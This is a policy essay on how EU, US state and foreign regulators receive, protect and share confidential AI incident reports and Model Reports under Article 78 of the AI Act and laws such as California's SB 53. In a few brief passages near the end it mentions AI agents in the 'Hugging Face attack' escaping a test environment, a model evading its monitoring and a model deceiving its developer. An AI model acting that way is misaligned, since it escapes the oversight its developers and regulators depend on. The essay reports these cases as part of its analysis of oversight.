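Article 78(1) covers the Commission, market surveillance authorities and everyone else involved in applying the Act. All of them must respect the confidentiality of what they obtain so as to protect, in particular:

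- intellectual property, confidential business information and trade secrets, including source code;
- the effective implementation of the Act, especially inspections, investigations and audits;
- public and national security;
- criminal and administrative proceedings;
- classified information.

The confidentiality duty does not protect trade secrets in cases that the EU's Trade Secrets Directive exempts, such as exposing wrongdoing in the public interest. The duty's purpose is "trustful and constructive cooperation" between EU and national authorities, according to *Recital 167* on the European Commission's AI Act site. An authority would be slow to share information if it feared that another authority would leak it.

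Because an EU regulation applies directly in every member state, the duty of confidentiality remains in force when a document is sent from Brussels to Madrid. This is an advantage over the American arrangements, in which a California exemption does not protect a copy held by a federal agency. The protection isn't entirely uniform, because authorities respect confidentiality "in accordance with Union or national law" and national secrecy rules vary.

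Under Article 78(2), authorities may request only data that is "strictly necessary" for assessing risk and exercising their powers. They must have adequate cybersecurity and delete data once they no longer need it for the purpose for which they obtained it. The Act sets no security standard or fixed retention period. The necessity limit applies to requests, so it would cover the Spanish authority's letter to the AI Office but would not obviously cover a Model Report that a developer files under the Code without being asked.

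The Omnibus added a stricter use limitation in Article 75a(8), which allows information that the AI Office collects with its new powers over AI *systems* to be used only for the purposes of the Act. A recital adds that authorities may use such information to enforce the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, only if the company agrees. Articles 88 to 94, which govern the *models*, have no equivalent rule. A developer could argue that the deletion duty implies one, since an authority that must delete data once it has served its purpose can hardly keep it for another. This argument is reasonable, but an explicit rule would be safer.

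Under Article 78(4), none of this affects the authorities' rights and duties to exchange information and circulate warnings, including across borders. The AI Office therefore could not turn down a valid request under Article 75(3) on the ground that the material is confidential. It would send the material, and the recipient would have to protect it. The paragraph also preserves duties to provide information under national criminal law, so a developer or an authority could not rely on Article 78 alone to resist a prosecutor's lawful demand. (Article 78(5) deals separately with regulators outside the EU.)

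### Which files need prior consultation

Some shared files get an extra safeguard. Under Article 78(3), an authority that received information in confidence must consult the national authority it came from, and the body using the system, before disclosing it. The rule applies only if three conditions hold:

- the information concerns a high-risk system for biometrics, law enforcement, or migration and border control;
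- police, border, immigration or asylum authorities use that system;
- disclosure would jeopardize public and national security interests.

General-purpose models are not on the list. If the AI Office sends part of a Model Report to Spain, Article 78(3) does not require Spain to consult the AI Office or the developer before disclosing it further. Article 78(3) would not fit this case well even if it covered these models, because it protects the "originating national competent authority" and this document came from a developer through an EU office. The safeguard could cover model information indirectly, for instance if a border agency used a face-recognition system built on a frontier model and the system's file described the model. Even then, the authority consulted could not veto disclosure.

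This looks like a gap, because a Model Report can be as sensitive as a file on police software. The ordinary duty of confidentiality still applies, so Spain could not simply publish the report, but the developer has no guarantee of a warning before a copy is passed on.

### What developers may redact

Signatories to the Code of Practice give the AI Office unredacted access to their safety frameworks and Model Reports. They may redact a Model Report only where a national security law that binds them requires it. This exception could become important for an American developer if the US government classified the results of certain tests. Signatories can deliver a Model Report through a secure channel that the AI Office specifies.

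Signatories, by contrast, redact serious-incident reports only as far as other EU law requires. These redactions would mainly cover personal data about victims or users. The risk of competitors learning something is not by itself a reason to redact.

Where the Code calls for publication, a developer that has signed it publishes only a summary, and may remove anything that would weaken its safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. The developer must still leave that material in the copy for the AI Office, and nothing in the Code lets it mark the material as off limits to national authorities.

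The Code's chapter on transparency also covers requests under Article 75(3). Signatories keep standard documentation about each model and provide it when the AI Office asks, whether for its own purposes or on behalf of a national authority. If the Commission asks, a developer that hasn't signed must still provide the documentation that the Act requires.

### Requests from journalists and other members of the public

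The EU's general access regulation, Regulation 1049/2001, covers documents the Commission has received as well as those it has written, so people can request a developer's report from the AI Office's files. The Commission normally has 15 working days to answer, and it must release any part of a document that no exception covers.

Three of the exceptions fit these reports well. The Commission must refuse access if release would undermine public security, and no competing interest can override that. It must also refuse if release would undermine a company's commercial interests or the purpose of an investigation, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. If it is unclear whether an exception applies, the Commission must consult the company that supplied the document. A developer is therefore more likely to get a warning when a journalist asks for its report than when one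 authority passes the report to another.

Article 78 does not automatically settle these requests. In merger cases, the EU's Court of Justice has held that the access regulation and a law protecting business secrets must each apply in a way compatible with the other. In practice, the Court has let the Commission presume that releasing documents from merger, cartel and state-aid files would do harm, without examining each one. Whether that presumption extends to AI safety files is an open question. A developer's answers in an investigation resemble those files fairly closely, but a Model Report is more like the clinical study reports that drug companies routinely submit to the European Medicines Agency. In 2020 the Court rejected a company's claim that an entire clinical study report was confidential, and held that the company had to identify the passages that would cause harm if released.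 A developer would be wise to identify such passages when it files a Model Report.

National access laws govern the copies that national authorities hold. A journalist could ask the Spanish authority for the bias tests instead of asking the Commission. Unless it was clear whether a document from the Commission should be released, the authority would have to consult the Commission before releasing it, or could refer the request there. This rule covers documents that originate with an EU institution, so it would fit a summary written by the AI Office better than the developer's own report.

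### Does trade secrecy weaken oversight?

In *Secrecy Without Oversight*, an essay on a University of Oxford law blog, the Maltese lawyer Ian Gauci argues that Article 78 favors companies over regulators. An authority has to show that it strictly needs a document, he says, while a company can call the document a trade secret with very little evidence. The Act has no procedure for deciding who is right, so he expects companies to redact heavily or refuse, and authorities to spend their time litigating for access. He relies on the Court of Justice's *Dun & Bradstreet* judgment of February 2025, which held that a court or supervisory authority, rather than the credit-scoring firm, had to weigh trade secrecy against a person's right to an explanation.

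Much of this misreads Article 78. Gauci quotes it as providing that confidentiality "must not prevent or hinder effective enforcement", but the article does not contain those words. It also gives companies no right to withhold anything from an authority. It governs what authorities request and how they protect what they receive. Article 91 requires a model developer to "supply the information requested", and the Commission may fine a developer that does not.

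Gauci himself distinguishes between publishing a secret and showing it to a regulator who must keep it, and this distinction is the best reply to his worry. A company may have good reason to fear publication, because rivals could copy its methods, but that reason mostly disappears when the only reader is an official bound by Article 78. Article 78 depends on this distinction, though Gauci complains that the Act overlooks it. A rule on how authorities must guard trade secrets would be pointless if companies never had to hand any over.

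Gauci's criticism is stronger on procedure. A developer could still dispute that a particular document is strictly necessary, and the Act sets no timetable for resolving the dispute. If that happened with the Spanish authority's request, the 30 days could run out before anyone settled the matter. Gauci proposes giving companies 30 days to justify a claim of secrecy, after which the authority would see the material in a secure setting. The idea is sensible, though a shorter period would work better with Article 75(3). He also suggests secure facilities where experts could examine material that a company is reluctant to send, which would reduce the number of copies in circulation.

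Secrecy restricts oversight by people outside government. Researchers and journalists can't check whether the AI Office read a Model Report carefully or overlooked something in it. Easier access for regulators wouldn't change that, so outsiders would have to rely on the published summaries and the access regulation.

### The first requests to developers

The AI Office used its new powers within a month of gaining them. It sent its first requests for information on August 24, 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model developers in the EU. Mondaq's legal briefing *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives August 29. The earlier date is more likely because August 29 was a Saturday and Mätzler's firm dealt with the AI Office on behalf of developers.

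Mondaq describes two sets of requests. One asked developers about the safety and security of their models, independent outside evaluations, and monitoring after release. The Commission has not named the recipients, but Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the world's most advanced models. The other set went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data and had not taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. An October report, Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), says the Commission is reviewing answers about safety and security from more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese. The report may have merged the two sets. It also notes that a request does not mean the company broke the law.

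Mätzler adds that the documents were titled "Simple request for information", which raises a doubt about whether they were binding. Mondaq is probably right to call them legally binding, because Article 91 governs requests about models and has no voluntary version. Under the Omnibus, a company may decline a "simple request", although any answer it gives must be correct, but that rule applies to AI systems and not to models. A developer that ignored a request because of its title would be taking a considerable risk.

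According to Mätzler, developers of models with systemic risk also had to answer questions about their duties under Article 55. The AI Office can therefore ask how a company tracks serious incidents before one happens. The AI Office must copy its requests to a national authority only when they concern AI systems, so national authorities had no right to copies of these requests to model developers. As of early December 2026, there was no public report that the AI Office had passed any of the answers to a national authority.

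## When European authorities may share with foreign regulators

Under Article 78(5) of the AI Act, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the Commission and the member states may exchange confidential information, including reports that developers file in Brussels, with regulators outside the European Union if they have a confidentiality arrangement with them. As of early December 2026, there was no publicly known arrangement of this kind for AI with the United Kingdom, Japan, Canada or Singapore.

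### What Article 78(5) permits

Because the AI Office is part of the Commission, it could send a developer's incident report or Model Report abroad. A national authority could probably do the same with material it had received from the AI Office. If Spain's market surveillance authority had obtained pages of a Model Report, and Spain had its own arrangement with a British regulator, Article 78(5) would not require Spain to ask the AI Office before passing them on. It is less clear whether Spain could rely on an arrangement that only the Commission had made.

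The recipients must be "regulatory authorities of third countries" (countries outside the EU). The Act does not define a regulatory authority, and many of the AI Office's foreign counterparts do not regulate companies. The UK's AI Security Institute tests models that companies choose to give it. *Looking ahead* (2025), a policy brief on cooperation between the institute and the AI Office, notes that the institute handles companies' proprietary information while the AI Office is a regulator. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation also works through voluntary agreements. A strict reading of Article 78(5) would exclude both the UK and US bodies, although they probably know more about frontier models than most regulators.

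An exchange must also be "necessary", but the paragraph does not specify for what. Presumably it must contribute to applying the Act, for example by helping the AI Office trace stolen model weights. The rule is firmer for AI systems than for models, because under the use limitation in Article 75a(8) the AI Office could hardly send a file on a system abroad just to help another country enforce its own law.

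The exchange must respect relevant international and trade agreements, some of which limit when a government may demand a company's source code. Finally, the confidentiality arrangement must guarantee "an adequate level of confidentiality". The Act provides no test or procedure for assessing adequacy. EU data protection law does have a procedure, and the Commission used it in December 2025 to renew two decisions that let personal data move freely to the UK until December 27, 2031. Those decisions do not cover trade secrets, so they cannot replace the arrangement that Article 78(5) requires.

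The word "arrangement" seems to allow a non-binding text, which the Commission could agree on much faster than a treaty. The Council, where the member states' governments vote, would normally have to approve a binding agreement. In 1994 the EU's Court of Justice held that the Commission had exceeded its powers by concluding a competition agreement with the United States on its own.

Even with an arrangement in place, the Commission "may" share a file but does not have to. A foreign regulator has no right to the file and no deadline it can enforce, unlike a national authority that makes a valid request under Article 75(3).

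The AI Office can still warn countries that have no confidentiality arrangement if it leaves out confidential information. For instance, it could describe a new method of stealing weights without naming the developer it was used against. Article 78(4) protects such warnings, but it probably does not let the authorities send confidential details to a country with no arrangement, because it lifts only the limits in Article 78(1) to (3), not the conditions in Article 78(5).

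### Whether the developer must agree or be told

Neither Article 78(5) nor recital 167, both reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 78 Confidentiality*, requires authorities to get the developer's consent or to notify the developer.

A developer might still find a right to notice in older case law. In 1986 the Court of Justice ruled for the chemicals company AKZO after the Commission had given some of AKZO's documents to a competitor that had complained about it. The Court held that the Commission must first hear the company and let it challenge the decision to disclose. A developer could claim the same protection before its report goes abroad. The Commission would answer that AKZO's documents went to a competitor, whereas the report would go to a public authority that had promised secrecy. That difference is substantial, and the developer would probably struggle to overcome it if the promise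 was strong.

An arrangement could itself require consent or notice. The EU's existing arrangements in other fields differ widely on this.

### What the EU has agreed with other countries on AI

Niestadt (2026), in *EU-UK digital cooperation*, a European Parliament research note, describes the EU's digital cooperation with Britain as mainly dialogue, exchange of information and regulatory updates. The AI Office and the UK's AI Security Institute work together on safety and ways to measure advanced models. Niestadt describes only one signed arrangement between regulators, and it concerns online platforms. The Commission department that contains the AI Office made this arrangement with Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, in May 2024 to support enforcement of the two sides' online safety laws. *Looking ahead* recommended consistent channels between the AI Office and the British institute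 for reporting incidents, but advised the two to work separately where confidentiality required it.

Japan has come closest to a new agreement. A European commissioner said in September 2025 that the AI Office was exploring an administrative arrangement with Japan's AI Safety Institute (Sakamaki, *EU aims to strengthen cooperation with Japan on AI, digital regulations*, 2025). By May 5, 2026, the two sides had committed to signing a Cooperation Arrangement on AI research, innovation and safety (Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, *Joint Statement of the fourth meeting of the European Union*, 2026). It is unclear whether they have signed it since. In the same statement, they welcomed an arrangement on online platforms that the ministry and the Commission made "in their respective capacities as enforcers". The AI commitment has no similar wording, so the eventual text may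 have little to do with enforcement files.

Under a memorandum of understanding on AI, Canada and the EU exchange information on technical standards and on regulatory sandboxes, which let companies test products under official supervision (Government of Canada, *Joint Statement of the first meeting of the Canada-European Union Digital Partnership*, 2025). The statement mentions more detailed cooperation between the AI Office and the Canadian AI Safety Institute as a later possibility.

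Singapore and the EU signed an administrative arrangement on AI safety in November 2024. It covers the AI Office, Singapore's media and communications regulator, and the university center that serves as Singapore's safety institute. Its aim is to advance research, according to *Singapore and the European Union Agree to Strengthen Collaboration on AI Safety*, published by Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information. Either the Canadian or the Singaporean text could contain a confidentiality clause, but a promise to keep joint research private would not necessarily cover a developer's incident report.

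It is harder to establish whether the AI Office has a confidentiality arrangement for developers' files with the United States or South Korea, since regulators do not always announce such arrangements. In April 2024 the AI Office and the US AI Safety Institute, as the Center was then called, agreed to a dialogue on scientific questions such as benchmarks and risks. South Korea has had a general digital partnership with the EU since 2022. Neither of these is a confidentiality arrangement for developers' files.

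The AI Office also belongs to an international network of AI safety institutes, along with bodies from all six countries. Members can compare research and testing methods through the network, but membership alone does not oblige them to protect each other's confidential files. In September 2026, the United States and China announced a channel for AI incidents (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*). The EU is not a party to that channel, so the channel cannot serve as the confidentiality arrangement that Article 78(5) requires.

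### How medicines regulators share trade secrets

European and American medicines regulators have exchanged confidential information since 2003. For years the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) removed trade secrets from documents before sending them, as the European Medicines Agency told the trade publication Pink Sheet. In August 2017 the two sides agreed to share trade secrets as well, according to *EMA and FDA to Begin Sharing Commercially Confidential Information* (Brennan, 2017). The arrangement consists of a written commitment from each side.

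US law lets the FDA give certain trade secrets to a foreign government. Before the FDA did so under this arrangement, its head certified that the European Medicines Agency and the Commission's health department had the authority and the "demonstrated ability" to protect them. The FDA decides case by case what to send in response to a request, and marks the information as non-public. The exchange does not require the drug company's consent.

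In return, the European side made several promises, of which the two most important for AI concern public requests and demands from courts or parliaments. If somebody requests an FDA document under the EU's access regulation, the European bodies will rely in good faith on any exception that applies. They need not do so if the company has permitted disclosure in writing or the United States has declared a relevant public health emergency. If a court or parliament seeks the document, the European bodies will promptly tell the FDA, as long as this does not harm the inquiry. They will also tell the FDA if EU law changes in a way that weakens their promises.

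In those promises, the European bodies certified that they could protect information only "if and insofar as" an exception in the access regulation applies, as the Court of Justice interprets it. The text also creates no legal rights or obligations. Critics might therefore object that an AI arrangement in the same terms does not "guarantee" anything, because it is non-binding and subject to future court rulings. The Commission could reply that no regulator can promise to disobey its own disclosure law, and that the relevant test is whether that law protects the documents well. This view is more practical, but the word "guaranteeing" would at least require the Commission to examine the foreign law closely.

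The FDA had to sign a separate arrangement with each EU country before sharing unredacted inspection reports with it, and it certified individual agencies such as Germany's Paul-Ehrlich-Institut. Until a country had its own arrangement, the European Medicines Agency could give it other non-public information from the FDA, but not trade secrets. These limits avoid the problem in the Spanish example above, where a second authority could send a file onward under an arrangement that did not involve the first.

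### Competition cases with and without the company's waiver

Sharing can depend on the company's consent. The EU's competition agreements with the United States (1991), Canada (1999), Japan (2003) and South Korea (2009) exclude confidential information. If the European Commission obtains a company's emails in an investigation, it can send them to one of those countries only if the company signs a waiver, and a company hiding a cartel has no reason to help a second authority prove it. The Commission called this limit the "major deficiency" of such agreements, especially in cartel cases, in its *Proposal for a Council Decision on the conclusion of an Agreement* (2012).

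The proposal concerned an agreement with Switzerland, which took effect on December 1, 2014, and was the EU's first to let competition authorities exchange evidence, according to the European Commission's *Competition* (2014). Under the text the Commission proposed, an authority could send evidence without the company's consent if:

- both authorities were investigating the same or related conduct;
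- the receiving authority had made a written request that described its investigation and the law involved;
- the sender already held the evidence.

The receiving authority could use the evidence only for the purpose stated in its request, and never to punish an individual. It had to oppose third-party applications for the documents. The Commission accepted these terms partly because it judged Swiss confidentiality rules comparable to the EU's.

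Authorities still needed a company's consent to share anything it had submitted under a leniency program, which reduces fines for companies that confess to a cartel. Fewer companies would confess if their confessions were automatically sent abroad. The Swiss text allows authorities to transfer information that a company submits "pursuant to a legal obligation". AI incident reports are compulsory, so the same rule applied to AI would let authorities share them without consent. But a useful report also depends on the developer volunteering details that an authority would not know to ask for. An AI arrangement could reasonably let authorities share the required facts freely but require consent to share the rest.

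The newest agreement, with the UK, falls between the two models. The parties signed it on February 25, 2026, and it had not entered into force when the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Agreement between the United Kingdom of Great Britain and Northern Ireland* (2026) appeared in April. Freshfields' *EU UK competition cooperation agreement* describes it as allowing the exchange of confidential information only with the company's written consent, and adds that businesses find consent hard to refuse. The agreement's text is slightly looser, because authorities do not have to seek consent where their domestic law, which for the EU includes EU law, already permits them to share without it.

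That exception would have a large effect in an AI arrangement because Article 78(5) is itself a rule of EU law that permits sharing without consent once an adequate arrangement exists. If the Commission copied the British competition clause into such an arrangement, developers could lose the waiver the clause appears to give them.

| | Medicines: US | Competition: US, Canada, Japan, South Korea | Competition: Switzerland (2012 text) | Competition: UK |
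|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company's consent | Not a condition | Needed for confidential information | Not needed for evidence if both sides investigate related conduct; needed for leniency and settlement material | Needed unless domestic law permits sharing without it |
| Use by the recipient | Inspection trade secrets: civil and administrative regulation only | Depends on the waiver | Same or related conduct, and the purpose in the request | Competition enforcement, unless the sender agrees otherwise |
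| Onward sharing | Trade secrets only to member states with their own FDA arrangement | Depends on the waiver | EU national authorities, for limited purposes | Outside the EU's own competition authorities, only with the sender's written approval |
| Legal force | Non-binding | Binding | Binding | Binding once in force |

Other parts of the British agreement would suit AI files. The recipient must tell the sender promptly if it accidentally discloses information, and the protections continue after the agreement ends. The preamble acknowledges that the Commission and national authorities can share only what they obtained through their own investigations, which would stop Spain from sending the AI Office's documents to London. But the agreement lets authorities communicate by email unless they agree on something more secure, and an account of how attackers stole a frontier model's weights should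 have stronger protection.

### An incident report for Sacramento

Suppose a developer that has signed the Code of Practice tells the AI Office in April 2027 that somebody has copied the weights of its largest model. Nobody has been hurt, so California's law does not require a report. The AI Office learns that the thieves used servers near Los Angeles, and it wants to send the developer's report to Cal OES.

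The first difficulty is whether Cal OES, a state office, can be a regulatory authority of a third country. Article 78(5) does not limit recipients to national bodies. A 2017 agreement between the EU and the United States encourages insurance supervisors on both sides to exchange information and provides model terms for doing so. Because states are the main insurance regulators in the US, the agreement is good evidence that a state body can qualify. Cal OES's role is less obviously regulatory than an insurance department's, since its main work is emergency management and the state Attorney General enforces SB 53. But it receives compulsory reports and can designate federal standards by regulation, so it probably counts.

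The AI Office could then lawfully send the confidential report only under an arrangement that covers Cal OES. An arrangement with a federal agency would not automatically cover it. The FDA requires Spain's medicines agency to describe information in general terms, remove anything non-public and get the FDA's agreement before sharing it with Spain's regional authorities. By the same logic, a federal promise of secrecy would not bind California. The Commission would have to make an arrangement directly with Cal OES, or with the US government on terms that California had accepted. Whether the US Constitution allows a state to make such an arrangement is a separate question.

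Cal OES would also struggle to promise adequate protection. This theft is not a critical safety incident under state law, so California's public-records exemption would probably not cover the European report, and Cal OES would have to rely on the general protections for trade secrets and official information. The report would be least protected when Cal OES had no other way to get the information. If someone had been hurt, the developer would have had to file its own report with Cal OES, and the European report would mainly add detail.

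Cal OES could promise, much as European regulators promised the FDA, to use every available exception and to warn the AI Office of any request. It could also agree not to forward the report without approval, since California's law makes forwarding optional. A cautious Commission might accept those terms for a summary of the theft but withhold the technical account.

The AI Office could avoid all these steps by asking the developer to send the report to Cal OES itself. A developer can disclose its own information, and might well agree if it wanted help recovering its weights. If the developer refused, the AI Office could still send Cal OES a warning without the confidential details, but the warning would be much less useful if it didn't identify the stolen model.

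### The return journey from Sacramento and New York

If the AI Office wanted an incident report that Cal OES holds, Cal OES would have no clear authority to send it, with or without an arrangement. California's sharing clause does not list foreign regulators among its permitted recipients.

Cal OES could send the report to a federal agency, which might pass it on. But the Commerce Department, for example, would need legal authority comparable to the FDA's for medicines to disclose any trade secrets in the report. The federal agency would also then have a copy.

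The AI Office may not need Cal OES's copy, because it can use Article 91 to question a developer that sells its model in the EU. However, it has to know what to ask for. If it had not heard about an incident, a short message from Cal OES would be enough to prompt a request, but the fact that a particular developer had reported one may itself be confidential.

New York's law gives the DFS office more freedom to share, because on a broad but uncertain reading the office may send the Commission both incident reports and internal-use summaries. The summaries could be especially useful to the AI Office because they may describe unreleased models for which it has no Model Report.

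New York's exemption from its public-records law would not apply to a copy of the summary held in Brussels, but EU law would give that copy a fair amount of protection. Article 78(1) would cover it if the AI Office obtained it while applying the Act. The EU's access regulation also requires the Commission to refuse a request if disclosure would harm international relations, an exception that suits a document supplied in confidence by a foreign authority. The Commission would have to show how disclosure would cause that harm, so the DFS office would be wise to get a written promise of secrecy before sending anything.

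New York's law does not require that promise, so the DFS office could send the AI Office a summary before the two had any arrangement. The AI Office would need an arrangement before it could send the DFS office a confidential Model Report.

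## Whether deference and sharing widen scrutiny

Sending a confidential report to another office increases scrutiny only if somebody there can understand it or act on it. It therefore helps to count separately how many authorities receive a report, how many have the staff and expertise to assess it, and how many have the power to act on it. Deference and sharing can raise one of these numbers while lowering another.

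### Who receives, who can assess and who can act

Suppose a federal law required developers to report incidents to the Commerce Department. Without a deference clause, a developer would write separate reports for the department and New York. Under New York's clause, it would send one report to both, so there would still be two recipients. California's clause would cut the number from two to one, because Cal OES would get no copy. In this example, the federal law adds a recipient, and a deference clause can at best keep the state as the other.

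Voluntary guidance works differently because a developer that had been reporting only to the DFS office could choose to follow designated guidance, report to a federal agency and send the DFS office a copy. Two agencies would then receive its reports instead of one. In California, the federal agency would replace Cal OES as the recipient. This might still improve the assessment if the guidance directed reports to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, because the Center tests frontier models and Cal OES does not.

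Even fewer authorities have the power to act on a report. SB 53 doesn't let Cal OES make a developer fix or withdraw a model. California's Attorney General can seek penalties if a large developer reports late, misleads people about catastrophic risk or breaks its own published safety framework, but a prompt and honest report of an alarming incident might reveal none of these violations. By contrast, the AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate a model, require the developer to reduce a systemic risk, and restrict the model on the EU market or withdraw it.

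| Arrangement | Authorities that receive the report | Ability to assess it | Power to act on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deference with copies (New York) | Unchanged if the federal duty is binding; one more if it is voluntary | Improves if a capable federal agency would not otherwise have seen the report | State keeps the facts it needs to enforce |
| Deference without copies (California, Illinois) | One fewer if the federal duty is binding; unchanged if voluntary | Depends on the federal agency | State may never learn of a violation |
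| Discretionary transmission (all three states) | More, if the office chooses | Depends on who gets the report | Adds the recipient's own powers |
| Exchange within the EU | One more for each valid request | National authority gets the parts relevant to a product | National authority can act against the product |
| Exchange with foreign regulators | No AI arrangement publicly known | Could be high | Depends on foreign law |

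Discretionary transmission and EU exchange have an advantage over deference because they add a recipient without removing one. Their value depends on how capable the recipients are.

### Two positions at Cal OES

The California governor's budget for 2026–27 proposed two positions and $618,000 a year for Cal OES to carry out SB 53, according to the California Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2026). Cal OES would have 1,914 positions in total. The same budget proposed three positions and $668,000 to help cities and counties plan pet rescues during evacuations. The committee's staff described the SB 53 money as paying for the two reporting channels and did not mention analysis of the reports submitted through them.

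California's Department of Justice, which the Attorney General runs, would get $2.2 million in the first year and eight new positions for SB 53, four times as many as Cal OES. But it receives the incident reports only if Cal OES decides to forward them. The final amounts may differ, because these were proposals and the committee's staff recommended on March 5 that legislators leave both open.

Two people could probably handle a few short incident reports and a quarterly batch of summaries from each large developer, but they could hardly investigate how a model evaded its monitoring. They have some help nearby, since Cal OES presents SB 53 reporting on the page of its Cybersecurity Integration Center. The center's staff should understand a theft of model weights better than a model that deceives its developer. Cal OES has also hired someone who co-wrote *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues,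 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53. It supports the law as a way to gather evidence for later policy, but concludes that California needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and assessment.

Outside auditors may eventually supply some of that capacity. Newsom has signed SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent audits of AI systems and models, and AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors (CBS News, *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*). Auditors would still need access to the confidential reports, and the need-to-know rule could hinder their access to internal-use summaries.

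The New York and Illinois offices are harder to judge because their duties don't start until January 2027. The AI Office is much larger. The Commission put its staff at more than 125 in 2025, although many work on research funding and industrial policy. The office can also call on the scientific panel's 60 experts. On expertise alone, California would gain more from sharing its reports with the AI Office than the AI Office would from sharing its own with California.

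### What another reader could add

*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) makes the most direct case for sharing. Arnold and Llerena argue that once a developer has written a report, society has already paid most of the cost, so leaving it with a state agency of limited authority wastes most of the benefit. States often lack the expertise to deal with national security, and the federal government will take the lead on it anyway. Arnold and Llerena consider internal-use assessments among the most likely sources of information relevant to national security, and are puzzled that some states restrict sharing them.

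The best reply is that an expert can't do much with a "short and plain statement". After the Hugging Face attack, Arnold and Llerena listed what outsiders would need to know, including how hard the test environment was to escape, what instructions and incentives the agents had, and how long OpenAI took to notice. No state requires any of this in an incident report. If a federal specialist received the same statement as Cal OES, the specialist's main advantage would be asking better questions. That is still useful if the specialist can compel answers, as the AI Office can under Article 91, or has a working relationship with the developer, as the Center does with OpenAI and Anthropic.

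Even experts with access can miss a lot. METR and Redwood Research, two AI research groups, investigated the Hugging Face attack with OpenAI's permission. Mission Local reports that OpenAI limited them to an 18-day period, though the company had detected irregular activity in May. It also reports that the groups agreed not to examine how effective OpenAI's safeguards were.

Sharing could also help an authority compare developers, although each state office can already make most of these comparisons because it receives reports from every frontier developer its law covers. If three companies reported similar monitoring failures within a month, an official who saw all three reports might suspect a common cause. Deference could make comparison harder if the state doesn't receive copies of the reports developers file federally. If OpenAI declared its intent to use a federal standard and Anthropic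 did not, Cal OES would receive only Anthropic's reports, and a federal agency following voluntary guidance might receive only OpenAI's.

The argument about inconsistent filings is stronger. Suppose a developer told Cal OES that it had stopped a misbehaving model within minutes, and told the AI Office that the model had run for two days. Each account might look plausible alone, but an official who held both would know that at least one was wrong. California's Attorney General could then investigate whether the developer had made a false statement about catastrophic risk.

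A private group has already used this kind of comparison to make an allegation. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the Midas Project, an AI watchdog, alleged that OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including for loss of control, and had not done so for its latest models. The group was comparing public commitments with public documents. Regulators could run the same check on confidential documents, but only if a developer writes more than one account. New York's copy rule gives two authorities the same text, which prevents inconsistencies but doesn't help anyone detect them. An authority that wanted to cross-check a developer's account would learn more from separate reports, but deference clauses aim to remove that duplication.

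### Why more recipients can mean less checking

When several authorities hold the same report, each may assume that another is examining it. The DFS office might receive a copy of a federal report and wait for the federal agency to investigate, while that agency assumes the DFS office will raise any concern about a company it supervises. Neither law assigns the lead, but a written agreement could do so fairly easily, for example by making the federal agency responsible for technical analysis and the state responsible for checking deadlines.

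Sharing by the states is also optional. Officials can reasonably want discretion, because some reports will be too sensitive to circulate and others too trivial. But a legislature could still require the annual account to include the number of transfers. That would show whether officials were using the power at all, without revealing the contents of any report.

The public sees no more of a confidential report when governments share it with each other. In California, even legislators may receive redacted incident reports (CalMatters, 2025). Developers would probably write less candidly about technical details if their reports were published, but publication would have much less effect on whether they report that an incident occurred. Secrecy also makes it hard to tell whether the system works, and passing reports among more offices would not change that. At a hearing in August, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan,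 chair of the California Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53" (Mission Local).

### What other regulators accepted on the Boeing 737 MAX

Aviation regulators have relied on each other's work for decades. The manufacturer's home country certifies a new aircraft, and other countries validate the certificate by reviewing selected items instead of repeating the whole review. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the Boeing 737 MAX on March 8, 2017. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which had followed the project alongside the FAA, validated it 19 days later.

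EASA had largely accepted the FAA's findings on MCAS, flight-control software on the Boeing 737 MAX that could push the aircraft's nose down because of one faulty sensor. The FAA had delegated much of the detailed work to Boeing employees, and Boeing admitted in 2021 that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. Dozens of countries had let the aircraft fly, but most were relying on the FAA's assessment, which depended heavily on Boeing. Two MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people.

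The FAA then convened a review with NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities. The reviewers reported in October 2019 that the certification documents Boeing submitted contained no evaluation of MCAS as a complete and integrated function. They also recommended that the FAA check whether the office overseeing Boeing had enough experienced specialists.

EASA stopped relying on the FAA to decide when the 737 MAX could return to service. It insisted on approving Boeing's design changes itself, examined flight controls beyond MCAS, and sent its own pilots to fly the modified aircraft. It let the MAX fly again in January 2021, about ten weeks after the FAA did, and on slightly different terms. For instance, EASA allowed pilots to silence a false stall warning by pulling a circuit breaker, which the FAA did not allow.

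Regulators had good reasons to rely on one another. Air travel had become very safe under this system, and full certification by every country would have been very wasteful. Partial checking can also help. Before the crashes, Brazil's regulator listed MCAS among the changes on which pilots needed training, when most pilots elsewhere had never heard of it, although the regulator did not find the flaw.

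Unlike aircraft certification, the AI deference clauses concern incident reports rather than permission to use a model, so a poor federal review would not put a dangerous model on the market. But the same kind of dependence could arise if the federal agency accepted a developer's explanation of an incident and the DFS office accepted the agency's view. Two authorities would then have received the report, and neither would have tested the explanation. EASA could end its dependence because it had engineers and test pilots, could demand data from Boeing, and could keep the aircraft grounded in Europe. An office with two positions and a one-paragraph report could not do the same.

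### An OpenAI agent in an Australian Medicare portal

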